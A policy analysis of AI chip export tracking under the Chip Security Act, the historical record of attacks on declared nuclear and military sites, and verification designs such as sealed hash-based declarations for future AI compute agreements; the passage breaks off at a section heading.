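A rival may soon be able to count some of a state's chips without asking the state. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a means of tracking their location or monitoring inventories, to keep buyers from diverting them to countries such as China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the bill on 3 December 2026. The same day, Tim Scott,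 who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it still had to vote on this one.

Chips may not have to report their own positions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals as possible tracking methods. To use location signals, a server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber and return, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment can only make the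 chip seem farther away than it is. Replies to several servers can narrow the location to a country or region, which is precise enough to catch a smuggler but not to target a building.

An American register of chips would reveal more than the signals. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported. It would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement, so the rule might not take effect until December 2027. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, wants the register made compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the final negotiations.

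In March, the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. The company did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about this. On 30 November, without a law requiring it, Nvidia announced that it would make neoclouds outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, use its Fleet Intelligence software. The program monitors the condition of chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that it can also show roughly where they are. Nvidia had earlier resisted proposals for tracking hardware, saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

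These measures would show Washington little about China's main stock of chips. They don't cover Huawei's chips and would mostly miss chips smuggled before the rules take effect. Nvidia has also stopped selling China the most advanced chips it had a license to ship there. But the measures could expose newly smuggled chips, the part of China's compute that Beijing has most reason to hide. A newly smuggled chip that kept responding would reveal roughly where it was. If a chip stopped responding, Washington would learn only that something had happened to it, but a growing count of such chips would help narrow the very wide estimate of how many have been smuggled.

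A state that buys its AI chips openly from American companies is more exposed. The United States could end up with a nearly complete count of that state's compute, and perhaps a list of addresses, while the state would have no comparable view of American chips because the bill covers only exports. A third country could also obtain the register, either by stealing it or because Washington shared it. Before such a state agrees to declare its stock, it should find out how many of its chips the seller already reports. Declaring those chips to the United States would reveal almost nothing new, and the state could still ask for something in return.

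## Checking the record of declared sites

States have declared sensitive sites for decades, and attackers have struck some of them. The strikes alone don't show that declaring the sites was a mistake, because the attackers may already have known enough to strike. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear plants and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors check the declarations.

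| Site | Declared? | Attacked? | How the attacker or rival knew where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Yes | By Israel, 1981 | Foreign companies were building it in the open |
| Weapons and security sites, Iraq | Partly | By the United States and Britain, 1998 | Their own intelligence, and probably the inspections |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Yes | By Israel and the United States, 2025 | Intelligence services knew of the enrichment plants before Iran declared them |
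| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | No | By Israel, 2007 | Satellite images, then photographs from inside |
| Nuclear plants in India and Pakistan | Yes, to each other | No | Annual lists |

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

Osirak was a research reactor that French companies were building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had declared it, and inspectors visited the site. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, shortly before it was due to start. Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and wanted to strike before the building held radioactive fuel.

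Israel did not need a declaration to find Iraq's Osirak reactor, a large domed building that foreign contractors were putting up. Iranian aircraft had already bombed the site in September 1980. The timetable was harder to learn, and Israel had imperfect information about it. Israel attacked on a Sunday because it expected the foreign staff to be away, but a French technician was among the dead.

Declaring the reactor did not protect it either, because Israel thought the inspections were too weak to stop Iraq from cheating. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and the IAEA's member states later passed resolutions calling any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear plant a breach of the UN Charter. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, cited those resolutions on the day Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

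After losing Osirak, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, to about 90 percent for a typical bomb. The US Air Force's study of the 1991 war found that the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and that inspectors later uncovered more than 20. Aircraft hit the declared research center again, but planners did not know about most of the hidden program. This is the best evidence in the record that concealment can protect a project, although the protection lasted only until Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors.

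### The inspections in Iraq

In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programs. The IAEA checked the nuclear declarations, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, checked the rest. Iraq initially withheld much of what it was supposed to declare. The commission responded with surprise visits, cameras and eventually equipment to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units. It depended on governments for experts and equipment, and some of the experts came from intelligence services. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to collect its own intelligence, and officials acknowledged part of this.

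By then American and British forces had bombed Iraq, from 16 to 19 December 1998, after the commission reported that Iraq was not cooperating. Only about a dozen of the roughly 100 targets were weapons factories. Many others belonged to the units that protected Saddam Hussein and guarded his secrets. The inspectors had studied those units closely because they suspected them of hiding weapons. Some of what the inspectors learned probably helped plan the bombing, but nobody outside the governments involved can say how much, since the Americans also had information from satellites, aircraft and defectors.

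Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had feared something like this all along. In their account, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help organise Saddam's overthrow, not because it still had weapons to hide. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. Doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the invasion of 2003, after which American searchers found no stockpiles.

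Iraq is the case in which opening up to inspectors most plausibly helped an attacker. The damage probably came from the inspectors' access to people and communications, which went far beyond a list of factories. Advisers should therefore assess the risk of declaring sites separately from the risk of allowing inspections, even when one agreement requires both.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

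Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had declared all three sites, but its rivals knew about Natanz and Fordow before it did so. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz in 2002, months before Iran declared the plant. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, which lies inside a mountain, in September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said after the strikes that a military analyst had been studying Fordow since 2009, starting from photographs and other intelligence.

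Mahmoud Nabavian, an Iranian lawmaker and one of the inspectors' harshest critics in Tehran, made much the same point. Okaz quotes him as saying that outsiders usually found sites like Natanz through American satellites or security agencies.

Comparing declared sites within Iran is more informative than looking at the three famous names. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA judges that the June 2025 attacks affected eight of them, and Iran says they also hit a ninth. The nine were four enrichment plants, four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel, and an unfinished heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. The 13 that escaped included the power reactors at Bushehr, the Tehran research reactor and a waste store. Since Iran had declared all 22, declaration cannot explain why the attackers chose the plants closest to making bomb material and left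 the others.

Inspections may have helped with that choice. The plants' locations were known by then, but inspectors were the best source on what was happening inside. The IAEA regularly reported how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level, and the United States sits on the board that receives these reports. The reports made it easier to see which plants mattered most, but Israel also had agents in Iran, so it is impossible to say how much the reports added.

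Iran declared one site too late for the declaration to have guided the attack. On 12 June, the day before the first strikes, it told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked to visit immediately and Iran agreed, but the bombing began before anyone could go. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), issued in February, states that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was running or whether it contained nuclear material. By then, Iran had written that attackers had hit the plant. If so, they either found it without the inspectors' help or hit it as part of the larger Isfahan complex.

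### Iran's accusations against the inspectors

Iran's government first complained to Grossi in four letters between 13 and 22 June, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It blamed him for failing to act on its warnings of an attack and for refusing to condemn the attack. It also objected to his public remark that it would take "very, very destructive force" to affect Iran's facilities. It did not claim that inspection data had reached Israel. Iran would have had good reason to mention a leak if it had proof, but it wrote the letters during the bombing and may not have had time to investigate.

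Iran's parliament soon went further, accusing the agency of giving the United States and Israel intelligence that helped them attack nuclear sites and key personnel, according to Iran International. Nabavian claimed that inspectors had carried spying chips in their shoes. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reports that an adviser to the speaker of parliament said Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Nobody has independently confirmed any of these claims. Israel had another likely source of names in the large archive of Iranian nuclear documents that its agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

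Iran's complaint about the politics of the inspections is easier to support. Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025) reports that Iran accuses the agency of providing a justification for the Israeli strikes. The strikes began a day after the agency's board voted that Iran was in breach of its obligations, and the vote gave Israel a useful argument, whether or not it affected the timing. But the board was responding to Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations.

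### Losing track of the uranium

Inspectors had checked Iran's highly enriched uranium a few days before the first strikes, according to the IAEA. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. This uranium could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*. The attackers therefore knew how much material they needed to destroy, but after the strikes they could not tell how much was left.

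Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. That September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo under which inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. In its February 2026 report, the agency described regular vehicle traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan. It also confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there, as The Express Tribune (2026) noted. The tunnels appear to have survived the attacks of 2025.

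The report is dated 27 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. A campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the report cannot have prompted it. The IAEA's June report describes strikes on three nuclear sites: Natanz, Bushehr and a heavy-water plant at Khondab, which does not count as a nuclear facility under the inspection rules. The tunnels are not among them. Iran had kept inspectors out of the damaged sites for eight months, but this did not stop the attackers from returning to Natanz.

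By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had regular access only to Bushehr. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi said at the time that the agency could not tell where the rest of Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium about 18 months earlier. Washington was offering $20 million for information about the program, and when asked about the reward, Grossi said the best information came from inspectors.

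Iran is keeping inspectors out partly because of concerns about targeting. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the request to visit bombed sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to Al-Manar's *Iran* (2026), a report by a Lebanese channel that supports Tehran. Whatever the agency's motives, a visit would show what had survived, which a government considering another strike would want to know. Iran demands a permanent end to the war before it will readmit inspectors. Grossi had answered a similar demand in February by writing that Iran could not make its treaty duties conditional on the removal of threats.

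Hiding the uranium probably protects it for now, because an attacker cannot be confident of hitting it. But while the uranium is hidden, Iran cannot show that it isn't building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, probably survived, possibly at the plant inspectors have never seen. Anyone who already suspects Iran can infer that it may be using the surviving centrifuges to enrich the missing uranium for a bomb. Concealment therefore gives Iran's rivals a motive to attack even as it makes a successful attack harder.

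### Syria's hidden reactor

Syria had a duty to declare its reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it kept the site hidden. North Korea helped build the reactor. Outer walls and a false roof disguised its shape, and American analysts had seen the building in satellite pictures without knowing its purpose. They learned what it was in the spring of 2007, when Israel obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September.

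Syria had hidden the use of one building at al-Kibar, so a single leak exposed the whole project. Syria also lost the political protection that a declared site might have had. Governments around the world had condemned the attack on Osirak, but few protested over al-Kibar, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, could not complain that Israel had destroyed one. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

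Israel destroyed both a reactor that Iraq had declared and one that Syria had hidden, because it expected each to produce plutonium for a hostile state.

### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The idea gained force in the mid-1980s, when Pakistan feared that India would copy the Osirak raid and bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every January. The agreement's definition of an installation covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants and large stores of radioactive material, but does not mention missile bases.

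Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that India and Pakistan have never held official talks on nuclear arms control, which makes this agreement unusual. It has no inspections, and each side decides what to list. After the first exchange, in 1992, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. The governments still kept exchanging lists, including during later crises.

The agreement had its hardest test in May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan after a deadly attack on tourists in Kashmir. In four days of fighting, both countries used missiles, drones and aircraft, and India hit several Pakistani air bases. One of them was near Kirana Hills, where outside analysts think Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied rumors that India had bombed the hills, and the IAEA said that no radiation had leaked from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. Neither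 side is confirmed to have attacked a listed installation. On 1 January 2026, the two governments exchanged lists for the thirty-fifth year running.

So two hostile states have given each other coordinates for decades, and neither has used them for an attack. It is harder to judge how much the lists contributed to this restraint. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border, so they would have had good reasons to spare these sites without any agreement. The lists also came with a promise not to attack, and they leave out the weapons that each side would most want to destroy. A trailing AI power that declared its data centers without such a promise would be in a weaker position than either country.

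### Russian bombers and the New START treaty

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit bombers parked at several air bases. The operation took 18 months to plan. CSIS says it successfully targeted 40 aircraft and cites experts who think the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. American officials estimated at the time that about 20 aircraft were hit and ten destroyed.

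Nothing in New START says that bombers must stand outside, although people soon claimed online that the bombers were in the open because the treaty required it. Article X bars each side from concealment that would stop the other from verifying compliance by satellite, but it exempts "environmental shelters" for strategic weapons, which include hangars.

The claim may come from the 1991 START treaty, which let either side ask the other to display the bombers at one base in the open for a few hours, a limited number of times a year. That treaty expired in 2009, and New START did not keep the rule.

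The United States kept B-2 bombers in hangars throughout the life of New START, which also contradicts the claim. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, two years before the attack, and its bombers were still outside. Some of the aircraft that Ukraine hit were Tu-22M3s, which the treaty did not cover. A simpler explanation is that large hangars are expensive and that Russia did not expect drones to appear beside bases thousands of kilometers from Ukraine.

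New START required the United States and Russia to tell each other where they based their bombers. But Ukraine, which attacked Russian bombers at their bases in 2025, was not a party to those exchanges, and anyone could see the aircraft in commercial satellite pictures. Russia's mistake was to leave them unprotected at well-known bases.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Iraq in the 1990s is the only case here in which the attacker clearly needed the target's disclosures. That is reassuring, but there are very few cases. Osirak and the June 2025 strikes on Iran are the two clearest examples of an attack on declared sites whose locations the attacker already knew. If declarations gave attackers crucial help half the time, two cases in a row without it would still occur one time in four. Counting Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan separately would add little, since the same governments chose all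 three in the same war.

The record also leaves out sites that nobody ever found, so the known examples make hiding look less effective than it is. Outsiders learned about Iraq's secret plants because Iraq lost a war, and about al-Kibar because somebody obtained photographs. Also missing are attacks that leaders considered and rejected, some perhaps because they lacked information that a declaration would have supplied.

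Attackers' motives explain their choice of targets better than disclosure does. Israel wanted to stop hostile states from building bombs. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike in May 2026 damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah civilian power plant in the United Arab Emirates. That plant was also under IAEA inspection, but the strike took place during a wider war in the Gulf.

Nuclear plants are also an imperfect guide to AI, because an enrichment plant, unlike a data center, has so few uses that finding it reveals its purpose. Iran's uranium is a closer match for a stock of chips, because both can be counted and moved. The attackers could tell from the verified total of uranium that some of it was unaccounted for after their strikes, but the total did not show them where to strike.

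## Designing a declaration that proves compliance without exposing targets

Attackers could not tell from the verified total of Iran's uranium where to strike. Drafters of arms agreements have long tried to achieve this deliberately, by looking for facts that show a rival whether a state is keeping its promises but do not help the rival hit anything. American and Soviet officials developed several ways to do this for missiles, and researchers have since added cryptographic methods. Most of these have a counterpart for AI chips, although chips, unlike missiles, must stay connected to power to be useful.

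### Showing the number and hiding the positions

The American MX plan of 1979 would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters while letting the Soviet Union count them. Each missile would have had its own loop of road with 23 shelters. According to The New York Review of Books, every shelter would have had four portholes in its roof, which the Americans would have opened from time to time so that Soviet satellites could see one missile and 22 empty shelters on the loop. An unmanned transporter could then have moved the missile at 30 miles an hour. Even after a warning of attack, it could in theory have reached any of the 23 shelters in the 20 minutes before Soviet warheads arrived.

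Soviet analysts would have known that there were only 200 missiles, but their knowledge of where each one was would have gone out of date within minutes. An attacker that aims two warheads at each target needs 400 to hit 200 missiles it can locate, and 9,200 to hit all 4,600 shelters. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's commentary on the 1991 START treaty, lists 9,416 Soviet ballistic missile warheads in 1990.

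This protection would have failed if the Soviet Union had built many more warheads. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that without limits on Soviet warheads the system might need to grow or add missile defenses. The SALT II treaty would have set such limits, but the US Senate never approved it. The plan also required every shelter and transporter to look the same to every Soviet sensor, because one telltale difference would have revealed all 200 missiles.

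The plan was abandoned mainly because of cost and politics. Time's *Wanted* put the price at $40 billion and reported that critics, including Ronald Reagan, then a presidential candidate, called it "technologically dubious and ridiculously expensive". According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the Reagan administration took office certain it wanted the missile but wary of the political trouble over where to put it. In March 1981 it appointed a panel to review the alternatives.

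Reagan rejected the shelters and halved the number of missiles to 100, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* (1988). He proposed existing silos, then new silos packed close together, and returned to existing silos after Congress rejected the new ones. Congress approved only 50 missiles until the administration found a safer way to base the rest. So the United States put its most accurate land-based missiles in silos that it considered vulnerable. The porthole method never had a real test, but its critics' main complaints were about other things, and GAO suggested that some of the verification features might be unnecessary.

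UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposed a cheaper version for silos in its *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025). A state promises to load no more than a certain number of silos and commits to an encrypted declaration. It then shows satellites that silos chosen with the help of a public random number generator are empty. It can do this without a treaty partner. If China showed that 20 of its 320 new silos were empty, an attacker aiming two warheads at each of the others would need 600 instead of 640, until China moved its missiles.

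The AI version would be a set of identical halls, only some of which contain chips. At Epoch AI's prices, building three halls for every set of chips would cost about 60 percent more than building one. But satellites could tell from the cooling fans which halls held working chips, and moving tens of thousands of chips would take far longer than 20 minutes. The halls could therefore hide only a reserve of unplugged chips. That reserve might still be worth having, because a state under export controls could use it to replace chips lost in an attack.

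### START's rules for mobile missiles

The United States first wanted to ban mobile intercontinental missiles, and Reagan proposed this in 1985. But the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed them under detailed rules. The table is based on the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*.

| Rule | Main figures | What the other side could check | What stayed hidden |
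|---|---|---|---|
| Garrisons | Up to 10 road-mobile launchers in an area of up to 5 square kilometers | How many launchers each garrison could hold | Where launchers on patrol were |
| Deployment areas | Up to 125,000 square kilometers for each base | Whether launchers stayed in a known region | Where in the region they were |
| Factory monitoring | No more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers | How many missiles the plant produced | Where launchers later carried them |
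| Display on request | Up to seven requests a year, each covering no more than 10 percent of road-mobile launchers | Whether the chosen garrisons matched the declaration | The rest of the force |
| Dispersal in a crisis | No limit on number or length | That a dispersal had begun | Nearly everything until it ended |

For a display, the inspected state had 12 hours from the request to open the roofs of its shelters and bring the launchers fully or halfway out. The launchers stayed in view until 18 hours after the request. Each missile for a mobile launcher also carried a unique identifier that inspectors could match against the records.

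A deployment area was nearly as big as Greece. With the illustrative lethal radius of 3 kilometers used earlier, one warhead covers about 28 square kilometers, so covering the whole area would take about 4,400 warheads, or 5,300 allowing for overlap. The treaty allowed each side only 4,900 ballistic missile warheads in total. But one warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a garrison of 5 square kilometers, so the force was safe only if it left in time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour would need about five hours to reach the edge of its deployment area.

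The treaty let either state disperse its whole force whenever it liked, hide its launchers under cover in the deployment areas, and suspend inspections and displays until four days after the dispersal ended. It therefore revealed most about the launchers in peacetime, when satellites could already photograph the garrisons, and least when an attack was likely. This is the main reason a state with a mobile force could accept it. Each side could also observe the other's weapons, and a state had to give six months' notice before withdrawing.

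The two governments exchanged their most sensitive data, coordinates and site diagrams, under a separate classified agreement, and the treaty barred them from publishing it unless both agreed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*, each side gave coordinates for every silo, which could not move, but for mobile missiles it gave only the coordinates of facilities and deployment areas.

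Factory monitoring carries over well to AI. China's own AI chips come from very few plants, so monitors at the gates could count them without learning where they went. The count would miss smuggled chips and chips that left before monitoring began, so China would also have to declare its existing stock.

START's counting rule is also useful. It treated every deployed launcher as if it held a missile, so nobody had to check which were empty. An AI agreement could likewise count every data center as full, based on its power supply. Nobody would have to go inside, but empty racks would count against the owner's allowance. For the Horinger campus, where about a quarter of the racks are probably empty, the count would be about a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

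Declaring deployment areas protects data centers less well than mobile launchers, because a launcher can move after it is spotted. A state could declare that all its large clusters were in three provinces, but a rival that found one would still know where it was the next month. If the rival had a 5 percent chance each month of finding any given site, it would find about 71 percent of them within two years. A state that declares its AI sites therefore needs some other protection, such as spare capacity, a hidden reserve or a rival's promise not to attack.

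### Sealing the full list and opening it gradually

A state may be willing to disclose everything eventually but fear what happens if talks fail halfway. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe a scheme in which the state commits to a complete list at the start without revealing any of it, then opens one entry at a time.

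Suppose a state has four sites. It writes an entry for each, with the address, the number of chips and a long random number. It runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text or find a different text that gives the same string. The state joins the strings for sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for sites 3 and 4, then joins and hashes those two results. It publishes only the final string.

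To open the entry for site 4, the state gives inspectors that entry, the string for site 3 and the joint string for sites 1 and 2. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites from these strings. They repeat the hashing, and if the result matches the published string, the entry was on the original list, word for word.

The random numbers matter because there are few possible places. Without them, a rival could write "a data center is here" for every point on the map, hash each version and look for a match. Philippe and colleagues work out the case of North Korea, which they expect would have to declare 100 to 200 sites. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the country and give every point an entry. Most entries contain nothing, so the list doesn't even reveal the number of sites. North Korean diplomats could bring the whole declaration to the talks as a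 single string on a piece of paper. A grid over a box containing China would have about 8 million points, which a computer could still handle easily.

Entries can have layers. The outer layer might give the location of a storage site, and an inner one the number of warheads there. For a data center, the outer layer could give the address, the next the number of chips, and the innermost what the chips do. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposes similar sealed lists for warheads, since most states are reluctant to make a first declaration at all.

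A sealed list proves that a state hasn't changed its declaration, but inspectors have to open some entries and visit the sites to check that the declaration is true. Suppose a state has 40 sealed sites and has understated the number of chips at four of them. If inspectors open ten entries at random, they have a 70 percent chance of picking at least one of the four. For a 95 percent chance they have to open 20, which reveals the locations of half the sites. If only one entry is false, opening ten catches it 25 percent of the time.

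Opening entries cannot reveal a site that the state left off the list, so Philippe and colleagues propose challenges. If the United States suspects a place, it names the coordinates, and North Korea proves whether they are on the sealed list. Inspectors visit a listed site later, but an unlisted one gets a special inspection, so North Korea would take a risk with every site it left out.

A rival can also use challenges to search for targets, because it learns from each answer whether its suspicion was right. A rival with 30 suspected sites, ten of them real, could confirm all ten with 30 challenges. If the agreement allowed seven challenges a year, the number of display requests that START allowed, the rival would confirm two or three real sites a year on average. The weaker state should insist on such a limit.

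The list would also go out of date, because AI companies install chips constantly. Philippe and colleagues had in mind a freeze, in which North Korea would stop moving weapons between sites. For AI chips, the state would have to publish a new sealed list perhaps every six months, each tied to the one before so that the state could not alter past lists. It must also expect rivals to keep the old strings. Older hash functions have developed weaknesses, although Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful way to recover the text from strings made with the functions that American standards recommend. They suggest combining several functions so that the seal holds as long as one of them does.

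### What the AI proposals reveal

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks advanced AI would probably cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes MIRI's preferred course, in which states build the means to monitor and restrict AI development and eventually halt work on the most capable systems. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would limit the scale of training and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about two standard servers, to be housed in registered and monitored facilities.

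Such a register would remove nearly all doubt about secret projects, so a rival would no longer have that reason to attack many sites in order to hit one. It would also be a complete list of targets, and gathering small clusters into fewer places would make an attack easier. The draft treaty partly offsets this by stopping the race, since a rival gains less from destroying chips that nobody is allowed to use for a large training run. But if the treaty collapsed, the race would resume with whatever chips each side still had, and a trailing power has fewer chips to lose.

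A less demanding option is to exchange totals. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes that Russia and the United States confidentially tell each other twice a year how many sea-launched cruise missiles they have deployed, without saying which ships carry them. A confidential total of AI chips would keep sites' addresses secret and correct a rival's exaggerated fears, but it would also let the rival work out how many chips it had failed to find. If the state sealed its list of sites in a suitable form, a checker could also confirm that the hidden chip counts added up to the declared total, but not that each count was true.

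Acton and colleagues also suggest inspecting warhead stores that are supposed to be empty. The two sides would agree on the sites, and the host could cover sensitive equipment before the inspectors arrived. A trailing AI power could use similar inspections to show that particular data centers do ordinary commercial work. These inspections would reveal little about the sites that matter and would give the rival a reason to leave the ordinary ones alone.

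Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments run together. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips, and the secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Neither government would see the other's raw records. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that an outside monitor works only if both states trust it to detect violations and keep their secrets. The UN inspectors in Iraq lost that trust when their work became mixed up with American intelligence. A secretariat that holds both states' records would also be a valuable target for a third country's spies.

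Some proposals would keep the records at the site. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors could then check the owner's account of its training runs by examining a sample of chips. Other researchers would use an AI system as the inspector. Both states would approve the system and the machine it runs on. The system would read the records inside the data center and report only whether the owner had kept to the limit, and the states would then erase it.

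Nuclear scientists have worked on similar devices, called information barriers, which measure a warhead but show inspectors only whether it passes. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* also describes ways to prove that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics.

An AI inspector that gave one yes-or-no answer a month for each of 20 sites would release at most 240 bits a year, far less than the raw records contain. But both states would have to trust the machine. The inspected state would worry that it could leak more through a hidden channel, and the other state would worry that false records could fool it. The inspector also has to be at the site, so it does not hide the site's location.

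| Proposal | Exposure it reduces | Exposure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all large clusters | Strikes on ordinary sites, out of fear of a secret project | A complete target list |
| Confidential total | Addresses and uses stay secret | The rival can work out how much it has missed |
| Inspections of ordinary sites | Strikes on those sites | The uninspected sites look more suspicious |
| Joint secretariat | The rival does not see raw records | Theft or leaks from the secretariat |
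| Fingerprints on chips or an AI inspector | Models and research methods stay secret | Locations, and flaws in the checking equipment |
| Sealed list | Addresses stay secret until the state opens them | Challenges, and every entry once opened |

Daley judges such schemes by whether they can separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, a property he calls "filterability". Designers should state what each method reveals beyond compliance and measure how much a rival could learn by asking repeatedly and combining the answers with other sources. They should also limit how long anyone keeps the data and let the inspected state check how the other side handled it. Daley says recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far short of verifying a whole agreement.

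Declarations of use are the most likely to prove compliance without exposing targets. Whether a training run stayed under a limit is a yes-or-no question, and a good filter could withhold everything except the answer. Declaring an address does expose a target, because an inspector needs the same information to visit a building that an attacker needs to hit it with a missile. A state can only choose when to reveal addresses, how many to reveal and to whom. Totals fall in between, because they contain no addresses but help a rival that has already found most of the sites.

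Governments could test these methods before they agree to use them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to show each other their missiles and bombers before START took effect. Egel and Vaynman note that joint experiments at nuclear test sites changed both sides' views of what their instruments could measure there. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent 20 years on methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He thinks work on AI cannot take that long and suggests short cycles, starting with national or unofficial exercises. A small data center running a harmless training job would be enough for a first test.

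### Promises not to attack

A declaration is safer with a promise not to attack the declared sites, as in the agreement under which India and Pakistan exchange their lists. Barnett and Scher ask whether "credible non-aggression" could help move rival states from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement. They doubt that relying on threats alone would be stable, because states would have to see enough of each other's projects and be able to disrupt them, and both conditions could change.

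The promise not to attack could cover only sites that a state has declared and opened to inspection. This would reward disclosure and leave the rival free to act against a secret project. But a hidden reserve kept for protection would also fall outside the promise, and a rival that found it might feel entitled to attack. The agreement could avoid this by allowing each side a fixed undeclared reserve, too small for a dangerous project. Both sides would have to agree on the size, and neither could easily check that the other stayed within it.

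A promise against covert attacks is much weaker than one against open attacks, because a victim may mistake sabotage for an accident. Both governments could agree to report serious unexplained failures to the secretariat, but companies would dislike this, and each report would show a saboteur how well the sabotage had worked.

An advance-notice clause may give more protection than the promise itself. If a government must give six months' notice before withdrawing from the promise, as START required, the other side has time to move its most valuable chips and copy its models. A government that means to attack can still break the promise without notice, but it would have to do so openly, while inspections were still running.

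### How the order of steps changes the risk

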